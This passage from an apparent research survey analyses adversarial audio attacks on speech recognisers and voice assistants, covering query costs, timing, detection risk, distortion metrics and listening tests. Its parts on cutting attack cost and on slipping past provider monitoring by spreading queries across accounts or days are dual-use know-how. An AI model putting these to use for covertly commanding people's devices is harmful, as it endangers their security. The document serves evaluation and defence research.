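| 1 | 635 | $15.24 |
| 10 | 72.5 | $1.74 |
| 42 | 24.9 | $0.60 |
| 100 | 16.3 | $0.39 |

PhantomSound costs $0.60 per command however many the attacker wants, because each search starts afresh. Devil's Whisper becomes the cheaper attack at 42 commands.

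This assumes that one surrogate can serve that many commands, which may not be true, since Guo and colleagues describe it as limited to ten commands chosen in advance. If every new command needs as much training audio as the first ten did, the cost stays at $1.74 and PhantomSound remains cheaper. The real cost is probably in between, and measuring it would require training surrogates on larger sets of commands.

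PhantomSound's query count is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues give about 2,000 queries for a targeted example in the text beside their cost table, but the 25 minutes in the table implies 1,500. With 2,000 queries, the cost is $0.80, the saving is 54%, and Devil's Whisper becomes cheaper at 27 commands. Including failed runs brings PhantomSound to 2,900 queries per success and raises its cost to about $1.16. Devil's Whisper would need the same adjustment, but published success rates for it range from about 50% to 100%.

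The length of the training recordings affects the cost just as much. If they averaged 10 seconds instead of 25, Devil's Whisper would cost $0.84 per command with ten commands, not far above PhantomSound's $0.60.

### Current prices and billing units

Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing* lists two versions of the service. Version 1 costs $0.024 a minute, or $0.016 if the customer accepts data logging, and the first 60 minutes each month are free. Version 2 costs $0.016 a minute for the first 500,000 minutes a month. Google rounds each request up to a whole second. An attacker pays for queries that return an empty transcript, but not for those that fail with a server error.

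The rounding rule can affect an attack's cost more than the price does. Google Cloud's *Cloud Speech-to-Text pricing* lists a 15-second billing unit for the on-premises version, so three 7-second requests count as 45 seconds and cost $0.018. An attacker would normally query the online service, but applying this rule to both attacks shows how much the billing unit affects the cost comparison.

| Billing rule | PhantomSound, untargeted | PhantomSound, targeted | Devil's Whisper, ten commands, cost for each |
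|---|---|---|---|
| $0.024 a minute, 1-second units | $0.12 | $0.60 | $1.74 |
| $0.016 a minute, 1-second units | $0.08 | $0.40 | $1.16 |
| $0.024 a minute, 15-second units | $1.80 | $9.00 | $2.40 |

If audio is billed in 15-second units, PhantomSound's targeted attack goes from about a third of the cost of Devil's Whisper to nearly four times as much. Each of its one-second queries is billed as 15 seconds, whereas a 25-second training recording is billed as 30. Even with one-second units, a recording slightly longer than a second is billed as two. "Kitchen lights off", one of Guo and colleagues' targeted commands, probably takes more than a second to say, and billing each query as two seconds would double PhantomSound's cost.

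Guo and colleagues listed 2023 prices for the other services: $0.024 a minute for Amazon, $0.016 for Microsoft and $0.01 for IBM. At those rates, a targeted PhantomSound example cost between $0.25 and $0.60.

Google Cloud also offers a discounted rate of $0.003 a minute to version 2 customers who can wait for their transcripts. The discount is little use for PhantomSound, because each set of queries depends on the results of the previous one. Training recordings for a surrogate don't depend on each other, so they can be sent all at once. If Devil's Whisper could use the discount for training and the ordinary version 2 rate for testing, it would cost about $0.35 per command with ten commands, slightly less than PhantomSound's $0.40.

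Money is hardly an obstacle for attacks of this size. Version 1's free minutes alone would cover two targeted PhantomSound examples a month, or twelve untargeted ones. Money matters more for attacks that need hundreds of thousands of queries. Liu and colleagues estimate that 300,000 queries with a 10-second recording could cost up to $1,200 on Google's service, which is 50,000 minutes at $0.024 a minute. At version 2's price, the same queries would cost $800.

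### Waiting for the answers

Guo and colleagues say in their abstract that PhantomSound takes about 5 minutes for an untargeted example and 25 minutes for a targeted one. These times match the length of the audio, at one second per query. They estimated the waiting time by multiplying each service's measured response time by the average number of queries.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
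| Seconds per query | 0.29 | 0.58 | 26.31 | 1.35 |
| Untargeted example, minutes | 1.67 | 2.43 | 94.3 | 7.1 |
| Targeted example, minutes | 9.65 | 11.9 | 539 | 34.8 |

Google's service answers in less time than the recording takes to play, so the attack is faster there than the abstract suggests. Amazon's service takes much longer to answer because each recording passes through online storage first. A targeted example takes about nine hours on Amazon's service, even though it needs slightly fewer queries there than on any of the other services.

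The difference matters because PhantomSound's attacker has to prepare the perturbation before the user next speaks the command. The attacker might manage this during a single visit to an office or café if it takes ten minutes, but not if it takes nine hours.

These times assume that the attacker sends one query after another. They exclude failed searches and any time the attacker's own computer needs between queries.

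If the audio has to travel through a live channel, each query takes at least as long as the recording. TAINT's queries pass through a video call before they reach the recogniser. With a 3-second recording, 1,500 queries played one at a time would take at least 75 minutes.

### Exposure

Some queries are riskier than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, make this point about image filters, such as those that block nudity on social media. A harmless upload attracts no attention, but one that the filter blocks may count against the account. They call blocked queries "flagged" and propose the measure

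cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, including flagged ones, c_0 is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

They then counted flagged queries for existing label-only attacks on an image classifier and found that at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. For Sign-OPT, which both PhantomSound and TAINT adapt, the median was 2,873 queries, of which 1,528 were flagged.

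Comparing total queries can rank two attacks in the wrong order. Against a commercial nudity detector, an attack called RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A modified version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Facebook does, RayS uses up 25 accounts and the modified version 12. In the formula, the modified version costs less once c_flagged exceeds 0.92 × c_0, because it makes 86 more queries in total but 93 fewer flagged ones.

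How this applies to speech depends on the system being queried. A transcription service has no forbidden category, so "turn left" is as acceptable as "turn right", and an empty transcript is not a violation. Debenedetti and colleagues make a similar point about the nudity detector they tested, which is meant to receive nude images and charges the same for every image.

When a speaker verifier is used for login, every rejection is a failed login. Suppose the account locks after five of them. An impersonator can't switch to another account, as someone attacking a social media filter could, because the victim's voice is enrolled in only that one. An attack that needs 1,500 queries, half of them rejected, is then impossible unless the attacker can practise on another copy of the verifier. A low average query count would not help much either if most runs still produced more than five rejections.

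The riskiest queries to a voice assistant are those played aloud near the victim. PhantomSound sends most of its queries to a cloud service from the attacker's account, where the victim can't notice them. A useful report would therefore count queries to a public service separately from attempts on the victim's device or account, and would also count rejected or empty answers.

Transcription providers can look for suspicious patterns even when each query is harmless. Liu and colleagues warn that services limit the number of queries, and that many similar recordings in a short time can set off a provider's intrusion detection. For example, a provider could keep a compact summary of each recent recording, compare new recordings with those summaries, and raise an alert if one customer sends too many near-copies. Such a check could catch PhantomSound's targeted search, because it sends Google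 about 2,000 variations of one short command in under ten minutes.

A developer testing how well a service handles noise might do much the same thing, so a provider also has to know how often its check would flag innocent customers.

An attacker can reduce the risk by working slowly, which takes more time, or by using more accounts, which costs more money. If a provider intervenes after 100 near-copies from one account in a day, a search with 1,500 queries would take 15 days with one account or one day with 15 accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues' measure doesn't cover this kind of monitoring, because it counts only queries that the classifier labels as bad. For speech services, the number of queries an attacker can send before the provider notices would probably be more informative.

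### Attacks that need few queries or none

An attacker who prepares examples without querying the speech service pays it nothing and gives the provider nothing to detect at that stage. Some of the work moves to the attacker's own computer, which optimises the examples on surrogate models. The claim of zero queries is fair for preparation if those surrogates are public models, but any queries used to train them on the target's answers should be counted. Debenedetti and colleagues add that such training would also involve flagged queries.

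When an attacker plays an untested example in the victim's room, each play counts as a query to the target. Counted this way, ZQ-Attack used up to 30 queries per command in its over-the-air test, and NI-Occam used up to three per example in its main test. A few plays in front of the victim could be riskier for the attacker than hundreds of queries to a cloud service.

Low-query claims need the same scrutiny. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that needs about 35 queries per sample, which the paper describes as 97.7% more efficient than Devil's Whisper. The attack starts with synthetic speech of the target command, then changes the synthesiser's internal representation of the text and blurs the resulting sound. This makes the command hard for people to understand, while the recogniser still gets it right.

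ALIF's 35 queries are for one candidate recording. Cheng and colleagues made ten candidates per command and kept the best, so a finished command took about 350 queries, still 77% fewer than TAINT's 1,500. Devil's Whisper needs fewer, about 250 per command, if its surrogate is used for ten commands. ALIF may still be much cheaper because Devil's Whisper's training recordings are so long. With 3-second recordings, ALIF's 350 queries would come to 17.5 minutes of audio, against 72.5 minutes for Devil's Whisper.

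Cheng and colleagues also describe a version that optimises each candidate entirely on the attacker's computer and queries the service only once, to check the result. On average, it worked for about a third of the commands, compared with more than 90% for the version that uses feedback from the service. If the attacker still makes ten candidates per command, this version needs ten queries per command, or only about 30 per successful command.

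For over-the-air attacks, ALIF uses a different search with 20 candidate perturbations and ten rounds. It sends each candidate twice per round, once with added noise and once without, which gives the published figure of 400 queries. Like TAINT's 1,500, this figure is the full query budget.

Part of ALIF's saving comes from solving an easier problem. PhantomSound and TAINT have to hide a command in speech or background noise that a listener would accept as normal, while ALIF only has to make the command unintelligible. Cheng and colleagues say they don't compare perturbation sizes with those of other attacks because the aims differ. In their listening test, five native English speakers could still make out a good part of the commands. They rated the recordings 1.7 out of 4 for intelligibility on average, and their transcripts had a word error rate of 55%.

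The number of queries per usable example also depends on how long examples keep working. Cheng and colleagues retested ALIF's successful recordings after three months. All of them still worked on Amazon's service, about 92% on Microsoft's and 94% on Tencent's, but only 74% on the service of iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech company. At 350 queries per command, that comes to about 470 queries for each iFLYTEK example that still worked.

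## Computing the size of the perturbation: L2 distortion and decibels

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with several formulas, so the same faint noise can be reported as 10, 3.2 or 0.025, or as 12 decibels. Converting between these values takes only simple arithmetic if the paper gives enough detail.

### Five measurements of one perturbation

Suppose the carrier is one second of speech, stored as 16,000 samples between −1 and 1. The samples have a root-mean-square (defined below) of 0.1 and a maximum absolute value of 0.5. The attacker adds a noise δ in which every sample is either 0.025 or −0.025. Real perturbations are less regular, but this one makes the arithmetic simpler.

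The squared L2 norm adds up the squares of the samples:

‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²

Engineers call this sum the energy of the signal. The perturbation has an energy of 16,000 × 0.025² = 10, and the carrier has 16,000 × 0.1² = 160.

The L2 norm is the square root of that sum:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L2 norm of the perturbation here is √10, or about 3.16. It is the straight-line distance between the original recording and the altered version, with each treated as a point in a space with 16,000 dimensions.

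Root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude divides the energy by the number of samples before taking the root:

RMS(δ) = √(‖δ‖₂² / n)

This gives 0.025, the typical size of a sample, and it tracks the average strength of the sound however long the recording is.

The maximum norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest sample. Here it is also 0.025, because all the samples are the same size. In most real perturbations it is well above the RMS amplitude.

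The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two energies:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²)

The carrier has 16 times the energy of the perturbation, so the SNR is 12 decibels. Ten more decibels would mean a tenth of the perturbation's energy. At 0 decibels the two energies are equal. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025), a study of attacks on noise-removal software, gives the formula as 20 times the logarithm of the ratio of the unsquared norms. This produces the same answer because squaring a ratio doubles its logarithm.

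### PhantomSound's "L2 distortion"

Guo and colleagues define L2 distortion as the sum of the perturbation's squared amplitudes, which is the squared norm, written ‖δ‖². Earlier in the paper, however, they limit the perturbation using the unsquared norm, ‖δ‖₂. The distortion starts between 50 and 1,600, depending on which speech-like sound the attack adds. They compare the later values with a baseline of 10, which two volunteers did not notice.

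If 10 is a squared norm, the SNR in the running example is 12 decibels. If it is an unsquared norm, the perturbation's energy is 100, ten times as large, and the SNR is 2 decibels.

The starting values show that the distortion figures are squared L2 norms. No sample can exceed 1 in magnitude, so a one-second perturbation has an energy of at most 16,000 and an L2 norm of at most 126. An unsquared norm of 1,600 would need 160 seconds of sound at full volume, but PhantomSound's commands last only a second or a few seconds. A squared norm of 1,600 is loud but possible. Against the example carrier, it gives an SNR of −10 decibels, and a squared norm of 50 gives 5 decibels. Reaching 10 therefore requires making the perturbation 22 decibels quieter when starting from 1,600, but only 7 decibels quieter when starting from 50.

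The noise that PhantomSound adds at the start is further evidence of this. The program adds a random value between 0 and 0.1 to every sample. If the values are spread evenly over that range, the noise has a squared norm of about 53 in a one-second recording, close to the bottom of the reported range.

About 40 of that 53 would be inaudible, because the values are all positive and average 0.05, and a constant offset makes no sound. For attacks through a loudspeaker, Guo and colleagues use a filter that keeps only frequencies from 50 to 8,000 hertz. This would remove the offset, so the squared norm could fall by three quarters with no change in what anyone hears. Subtracting the average from δ before computing its size avoids this problem.

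### Length, sampling rate and sample scale

The next table changes how the example is recorded but keeps the perturbation equally strong.

| Recording | Squared L2 norm | L2 norm | RMS amplitude | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second, 16,000 samples a second, values from −1 to 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.025 | 12 dB |
| Ten seconds | 100 | 10 | 0.025 | 12 dB |
| 48,000 samples a second | 30 | 5.48 | 0.025 | 12 dB |
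| 16-bit integers | 10.7 billion | 103,600 | 819 | 12 dB |

The squared norm grows in proportion to the length of the clip, so a fixed limit of 10 is stricter for long commands than for short ones. A perturbation that runs through a two-second command must be 3 decibels quieter than one that runs through a one-second command to get the same score. The perturbation in *SOUNDBREAK*, by Hussain and colleagues, lasts ten seconds and repeats when the sound track is longer. Its squared norm would be six times as large on a one-minute video as on a ten-second one, even though the added sound is no louder.

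Sample scale makes the biggest difference. Many audio files store samples as 16-bit integers from −32,768 to 32,767, and software often divides them by 32,768 to get values between −1 and 1. Skipping that division multiplies the norm by 32,768 and the squared norm by about a billion. The error is easy to spot in an L2 norm but harder to spot in a maximum norm, because a maximum norm of 1 could mean the smallest possible change to a 16-bit sample or full volume on the −1 to 1 scale.

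SNR is the same in all four rows because the carrier's energy changes by the same factor as the perturbation's. It can still change if the perturbation covers only part of the clip. If the one-second perturbation sits inside ten seconds of equally loud speech, the carrier's energy is 1,600 and the SNR is 22 decibels instead of 12, because the recording contains more untouched speech.

*FAAG* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) speeds up Carlini and Wagner's attack by altering only the beginning of a recording. For one set of target phrases, the attack altered 46% of each recording on average. If the speech is equally loud throughout, the SNR for the whole recording would be 3.4 decibels higher than the SNR for the altered part. For the shortest alteration mentioned in the paper, 15% of the recording, the difference would be 8.3 decibels.

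Researchers can also compute an L2 norm on the spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how strong each frequency is at each moment, instead of on the waveform. Makarov and colleagues limited this norm to 10, which is not comparable to PhantomSound's 10. Across their systems and settings, Makarov's limit corresponded to average SNRs of about 7 to 13 decibels, with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 decibels across recordings. The SNR varies partly because the limit is the same however loud the carrier is.

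Halving the L2 norm of a perturbation on the waveform raises the SNR by 6 decibels, but when Makarov and colleagues halved their limit from 6 to 3, the average SNR rose by 11 decibels, from 21 to 32. This is probably because SGMSE+, the software they built on, normally takes the square root of each magnitude in the spectrogram. Halving a square root divides the original value by four, a change of 12 decibels.

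### The same energy in a tenth of a second

Of these measures, only the maximum norm changes if the perturbation's energy is squeezed into a shorter time. Suppose the attacker puts all of it into 1,600 samples and leaves the other 14,400 untouched. The squared norm is still 10 and the SNR for the full second is still 12 decibels. But each altered sample now changes by 0.079 instead of 0.025, so the perturbation is 10 decibels stronger while it lasts. If the carrier is equally loud throughout, the SNR within that tenth of a second is only 2 decibels.

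This matters for PhantomSound, whose added speech sounds last between 50 and 300 milliseconds. With a squared norm of 10 and the example carrier, the SNR during a single 300-millisecond sound would be about 7 decibels. During a 50-millisecond sound it would be −1 decibel, so the perturbation would be slightly stronger than the voice.

A tester can catch this by also computing the SNR in short windows, perhaps 50 milliseconds each, and reporting the lowest value. Pauses need separate treatment because the carrier has almost no energy in them, so any perturbation gives a very low SNR. That low value is still partly meaningful, since a pause does little to cover the added sound. Listening tests are needed to determine how much of it people notice.

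### Carlini and Wagner's decibels

Carlini and Wagner also report distortion in decibels, but their measure compares the highest peaks of the two signals:

dB_x(δ) = 20 × log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

The result is negative when the perturbation's peak is lower than the carrier's, and a more negative number means a quieter perturbation. The mean was −31 decibels, so the perturbation's peak was typically about 1/35 of the carrier's. The 95% interval ran from −15 decibels (about 1/6) to −45 decibels (about 1/180). The perturbations made for the greedy decoder were quieter, with a mean of −38 decibels.

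The distortion in decibels depended on the task as well as the attack. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 decibels. The mean rose to −18 decibels when Carlini and Wagner used targets with the maximum of 50 characters per second, and it was −20 decibels when they hid sentences in classical music.

Dropping the minus sign from Carlini and Wagner's measure does not give the SNR. In the running example, the perturbation peaks at 0.025 and the carrier at 0.5, so their measure gives −26 decibels, while the SNR is 12 decibels. Turning the perturbation down by 5 decibels changes the two figures to −31 and 17. To reach an SNR of 31, the attacker would have to turn it down by another 14 decibels, cutting its energy to about 1/25.

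The 14-decibel gap comes from the shape of the signals. Speech has brief peaks far above its average level, five times the RMS amplitude in this example, whereas the invented noise has no peaks at all. The exact conversion is

SNR = −dB_x(δ) − 20 × log₁₀(‖x‖∞ / RMS(x)) + 20 × log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / RMS(δ))

This conversion requires the peak and RMS amplitude of both signals. If the perturbation were isolated clicks affecting only one sample in a hundred, −31 dB would correspond to an SNR of 37 dB instead of 17 dB.

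Squeezing the example's energy into a tenth of a second raises the peak measure from −26 to −16 decibels but leaves the overall SNR unchanged. However, the peak measure gives a single click the same score as a steady hiss with the same peak. It also depends on the carrier's single largest sample, so if someone bumps the microphone and the carrier's peak doubles from 0.5 to 1, the perturbation appears to become 6 decibels quieter.

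*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), a study of a defence for speech recognisers, reports figures that allow a rough conversion between maximum norms and peak decibels. On the 16-bit scale, an average maximum norm of 81 corresponded to −45.3 decibels, and a norm of 500 to −29.4. Both pairs imply that the original recordings typically peaked at about 15,000, a little under half the maximum amplitude.

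Those carriers were the same 100 recordings that Carlini and Wagner used. The −45.3 decibel figure came from a version of their attack on the undefended recogniser and is 14 decibels lower than their original mean. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues chose targets from four fixed phrases, and their program, unlike the 2018 method, did not penalise the squared norm. Either difference might have contributed to the lower figure. A distortion figure therefore describes an attack with particular targets and settings, even if the recordings are the same.

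Later researchers have mixed up the two kinds of decibel. Makarov and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner for their SNR, which compares energies. Miao and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's symbol, dB_x(δ), but define it as the peak level of the altered recording minus that of the original, and report values of about 26 to 35 decibels. By that formula, at 30 decibels the altered recording would peak about 32 times as high as the original, which is impossible for speech recorded at a normal level.

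The published values must be something else. They could be Carlini and Wagner's ratio without its minus sign, or the peak level of the perturbation alone. For the target "call john smith", Miao and colleagues report 35 decibels for their own attack and 29 for the original. Their attack is quieter than the original under the first reading and louder under the second. They treat larger values as worse.

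### Which examples go into the average

A failed attack often has no final perturbation to measure, so researchers may average distortion over successful examples only. This favours attacks that fail on difficult recordings, because those recordings need the loudest perturbations.

Here is an invented case with ten recordings, five easy and five hard:

| | SNR on easy recordings | SNR on hard recordings | Success rate | Average SNR of successes |
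|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20 dB | 8 dB | 100% | 14 dB |
| Attack B | 18 dB | fails | 50% | 18 dB |

Attack B is 2 decibels louder than attack A on every recording where both work, though it appears 4 decibels quieter overall. Comparing them only on those recordings would rank them correctly, and the success rates would show how often B fails.

Something similar may have happened in the test by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, where the two attacks with the highest average SNRs were also the only two that ever failed. PhantomSound's results could be affected in the same way. Its program keeps a perturbation only after its size has fallen below a limit, so the average size of the kept perturbations must also be below that limit. That average excludes the failed searches for "call 911", for example.

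Carlini and Wagner's mean of −31 decibels does not have this problem, since their attack succeeded every time. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues avoid it by including failed runs in their average. In one test they capped the maximum norm at 500 and required the target transcript to survive their defence's processing of the sound. With the two strongest kinds of processing, no run succeeded and the reported average was exactly 500. That average is only a lower bound, since a successful perturbation would probably have to be louder.

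Miao and colleagues average the size of the perturbation over all their examples. Their success rate of about 90% is the share of characters that matched the target phrase, so the average includes perturbations that produced only part of the phrase and might have needed to be louder to produce all of it.

The average SNR also depends on whether the tester averages before or after converting to decibels. Suppose one example has an SNR of 0 decibels and another has 30. Their average is 15 decibels. But if the tester first averages the perturbation's share of the carrier's energy (100% and 0.1%) and then converts the result to decibels, the answer is 3. Averaging decibels lets one very quiet perturbation offset a very loud one, so the median and the loudest cases are worth reporting too.

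### SNR limits and scale-invariant SNR

Some recent work fixes the SNR in advance instead of measuring it afterwards. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, require an SNR of at least 27 decibels, which means that the carrier has at least 500 times the energy of the perturbation. They enforce this by limiting every sample:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ √(P(x) / 10^2.7)

P(x) is the carrier's mean power, its energy divided by the number of samples. If no sample of δ exceeds this limit, its RMS amplitude can't either, so the SNR is at least 27 decibels. The limit also prevents the attacker from concentrating the perturbation's energy in a short burst.

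For the example carrier, P(x) is 0.01 and the limit is 0.0045, or about 146 on the 16-bit scale. That is −41 decibels on Carlini and Wagner's scale. A limit of "27 decibels" therefore requires a much smaller perturbation here than a result of "−31 decibels" represents, although 27 looks like the weaker figure.

Failed and successful attacks must obey the same limit, so leaving out the hard cases cannot make an attack look quieter. Under the 27-decibel limit, perturbations made on public speech recognisers raised the average word error rate of privately adapted versions from 16.4% to 92.6%. Nafez and colleagues also tested limits from 17 to 37 decibels in steps of 5. The permitted amplitude falls by a factor of ten across that range, so the results show how much an attack depends on loudness.

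An SNR limit still depends on power averaged over the whole clip. If half of a recording is silent, P(x) is half what it would be for continuous speech, so the limit allows 3 decibels less perturbation power, but the perturbation may be just as strong in the silence as during speech.

Scale-invariant SNR deals with changes in volume. Suppose someone doubles the volume of a recording and adds nothing else. The difference between the new version and the old one is a copy of the original, so the ordinary SNR is 0 decibels, as if the added sound were as strong as the speech. The scale-invariant version first finds the multiple of the original that best fits the altered recording z, and counts only what is left over as noise:

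a = (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + xₙzₙ) / ‖x‖₂²

SI-SNR = 10 × log₁₀(‖ax‖₂² / ‖z − ax‖₂²)

If the volume is doubled, a is 2, nothing is left over, and the SI-SNR is infinite. Hussain and colleagues use this measure in *SOUNDBREAK*. It is a sensible choice there because their program rescales the sound after adding the perturbation.

Hussain and colleagues' results range from −11.48 to 0.56 decibels, and they describe values near or above zero as low distortion. In energy terms, this is a lot of added sound. At 0.56 decibels the original has only 14% more energy than the perturbation, and at −11.48 the perturbation has 14 times the energy of the original. Relative to the original, Nafez and colleagues' limit allows about 1/440 of the perturbation energy in Hussain and colleagues' quietest result. The *SOUNDBREAK* perturbations look smaller on a second measure, which compares spectrograms as images, and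 this may be partly why they are described as low distortion.

More distortion did not always make the attack stronger. On multiple-choice questions, the loudest of the seven versions had a success rate of 10%, compared with 89% for one that measured −1.77 decibels.

To interpret a distortion figure, a reader needs to know the formula, the sample scale, the duration, the sampling rate and which examples were averaged. A paper could report, for instance, "mean squared L2 norm of 10, samples from −1 to 1, one-second clips at 16,000 samples a second, averaged over the 68 successes in 100 attempts". If it also gave the carriers' mean energy, 160 in the running example, the reader could estimate the SNR.

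## Checking whether people hear the attack

A signal-to-noise ratio measures how much energy an attacker has added, which is only loosely related to what a listener notices. To show that an attack is hard to hear, researchers need to test it on listeners, or at least use a measure that predicts what listeners would report. Most listening studies of audio attacks are small, and several lack the controls that would make their percentages easy to interpret.

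### Equal energy, unequal audibility

The ear is most sensitive between about 2,000 and 5,000 hertz, and a 100-hertz tone needs roughly a thousand times as much power as a 3,000-hertz tone to be just audible. L2 distortion gives every frequency the same weight, so a low hum and a whistle with equal energy get the same score. Abdullah and colleagues describe an extreme case, attacks that send commands at frequencies above 20,000 hertz, which microphones pick up but people can't hear. Such a perturbation could have a very large L2 norm and still be inaudible.

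Loudness also grows much more slowly than energy. Abdullah and colleagues say a sound must have eight times the intensity to seem twice as loud, though many textbooks say ten times. At a factor of eight, raising the squared norm of a perturbation from 10 to 80 would only double its loudness.

A loud sound can also mask quieter ones. The effect is strongest for sounds close in pitch to the loud one, and it extends to sounds that come a few hundredths of a second before it or up to about a fifth of a second after it. A hiss that is obvious in a pause can therefore be inaudible during a vowel.

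How audible PhantomSound is depends on its timing, because the user's voice can mask it. The attack should tolerate timing errors of up to 400 milliseconds, but the voice masks almost none of a sound that starts 400 milliseconds after the user stops talking. Guo and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could play the perturbation repeatedly through a hacked loudspeaker until the user happens to give the right command. Most of those repeats would play when nobody is speaking, so no voice would mask them.

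Voices are particularly hard to hide because people are very good at following one voice among other sounds. Abdullah and colleagues list some of the cues listeners use, including pitch, intensity, context, memory and differences between what the two ears hear. Zheng and colleagues tested the crudest way of hiding a command, by laying a recording of it over the carrier. They set the SNR to 7 decibels, so the carrier had five times the energy of the command. Their 37 listeners heard talking every time and recognised 84% to 88% of the commands after one hearing.

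### How well L2 and SNR predict what people hear

Abdullah and colleagues call the L2 norm an inadequate measure of what people hear, because the ear does not respond linearly and a recording can be jarring even if its L2 distortion is small. According to Fang and colleagues, Duan and colleagues showed in *Perception-Aware Attack* (2022) that L2 correlates relatively well with human perception compared with other norms of the same family, such as the maximum norm. This seems to conflict with the first claim, but Duan and colleagues also found that the whole family correlates only weakly with perception, so L2 may be the best of these norms and still a poor measure of what people hear.

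Fang and colleagues responded by tying the perturbation to the carrier. In ZQ-Attack, every sample must satisfy

|δᵢ| ≤ ε × |xᵢ|

where ε is a fixed fraction. Squaring both sides and adding up the samples gives ‖δ‖₂² ≤ ε² × ‖x‖₂², so the SNR cannot fall below −20 × log₁₀(ε), which is 20 decibels if ε is 0.1. The same limit applies to any stretch of the recording, however short, so the perturbation has to go quiet whenever the carrier does. This deals with pauses but not with pitch. A high-pitched perturbation under a low note could meet the limit and still be easy to hear.

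In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) compared SNR and other measures with the judgements of 200 volunteers. The researchers altered ten-second music clips by adding one of three kinds of noise, shifting the pitch, changing the speed, or evening out the loud and quiet passages. The volunteers listened on their own headphones and rated how similar each altered clip was to the original, from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). Each of the 18,000 pairs of clips received at least five ratings. In a second test, the volunteers heard an original and two altered versions and chose the version that sounded closer to the original.

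SNR had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both put the clips in the same order. The best existing measure, which compares clips using features from a neural network trained on music, reached 0.35 on the ratings and 0.44 on the forced choices. Squaring the correlations with the ratings suggests that SNR accounts for about 3% of the variation in how listeners ranked the clips, and the best existing measure for about 12%.

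The choice of alterations partly explains why SNR did so badly. A clip played 1% faster soon falls out of step with the original, so subtracting one from the other leaves a large difference, even though many listeners would barely notice the change. SNR would probably do better on attacks that only add sound, as Occam and PhantomSound do. Liu, Sang and colleagues also simulated their perturbations with ordinary signal processing instead of running real attacks. Some were obvious, such as a pitch shift of up to five semitones.

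The ratings are also noisy, with as few as five per pair, and this limits how high any correlation can go. Even so, a model that Liu, Sang and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 0.65 on the forced choices, so the existing measures fell well short of what was possible.

### Occam's listeners

Zheng and colleagues also tested how audibility changes with SNR within a single attack, Occam. They made ten examples at each of six SNRs, aimed at Alibaba's and Tencent's transcription services, and recruited 30 volunteers who were "sensitive to sound". After hearing samples of each category, the volunteers classified each example as normal, noisy or containing talking. An example counted as recognised if the listener could make out more than half of the content.

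| SNR | Normal | Noise | Talking | Recognised after one hearing | Recognised after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 36.00% | 38.33% | 25.67% | 3.33% | 4.33% |
| 14 dB | 27.67% | 35.33% | 37.00% | 6.67% | 7.33% |
| 12 dB | 14.33% | 27.00% | 58.67% | 14.00% | 17.00% |
| 10 dB | 8.67% | 15.00% | 75.33% | 26.33% | 29.00% |
| 8 dB | 4.33% | 11.00% | 84.67% | 31.00% | 31.00% |
| 6 dB | 0.00% | 4.67% | 95.33% | 43.67% | 43.67% |

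Within this one attack, SNR tracks audibility closely. The examples become more noticeable with each step down the table, and the share of answers that report hearing talking doubles as SNR drops from 14 to 10 decibels. Someone comparing two versions of Occam could reasonably use SNR to decide which is harder to hear.

The results also suggest that people would often notice Occam's attacks, despite their 100% success rate. Occam's average SNR on commercial transcription services was 14.37 decibels. At 14 decibels, listeners called only about 28% of the examples normal, although they rarely understood the command.

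However, the table is a poor guide to other attacks. NI-Occam's examples had an average SNR of about 9.65 decibels, and listeners heard talking in only 26% to 32% of them, depending on the device the examples had fooled. Listeners heard talking in 75% of Occam's examples at 10 decibels. Devil's Whisper averaged 9.23 decibels, and listeners heard talking in 34% of its examples. A command laid directly over the carrier at 7 decibels was about twice as recognisable as Occam's examples at 6. Zheng and colleagues used a different group of listeners for the Occam table, which might explain some of these differences, but probably not gaps this large. The kind of sound an attack adds seems to affect what listeners hear at least as much as its energy does.

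It is also hard to know how much of the 25.67% at 16 decibels to blame on the attack. Zheng and colleagues don't mention playing any unaltered recordings to the listeners. They used songs as carriers in a related test, and someone listening for a hidden voice could mistake a singer for one. If listeners report talking in a share H of the attacked recordings and a share F of the clean ones, a rough estimate of how often they really hear the command is

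p = (H − F) / (1 − F)

This assumes that listeners who miss the command report hearing talking as often as they would for a clean recording. With H at 25.67%, p is 24% if F is 2%, but 7% if F is 20%.

The listeners also knew what to listen for, which probably made them more alert than someone playing music at home. If the same commands were played at several SNRs, a listener who had understood one at 6 decibels would recognise it more easily at 16. Both effects would make Occam seem more noticeable than it would be in practice.

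### PhantomSound's listeners

The evidence for Guo and colleagues' baseline, a squared norm of 10, is that two volunteers noticed nothing when the examples played through an LG monitor at medium volume. This can support a claim about those two people and that monitor, but it does not establish an audibility threshold, because the same squared norm can be inaudible under a loud voice and obvious under a soft one, and "medium" could mean almost any sound level.

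The main study had 20 participants, 13 of them recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. Each person heard six perturbations at four distances while pretending to talk to a voice assistant. They could answer that they heard normal noise, that the sound seemed abnormal, or that they understood it. At short range, most people heard the perturbations, but fewer than half found them abnormal. At 2 metres, about 10% found them abnormal.

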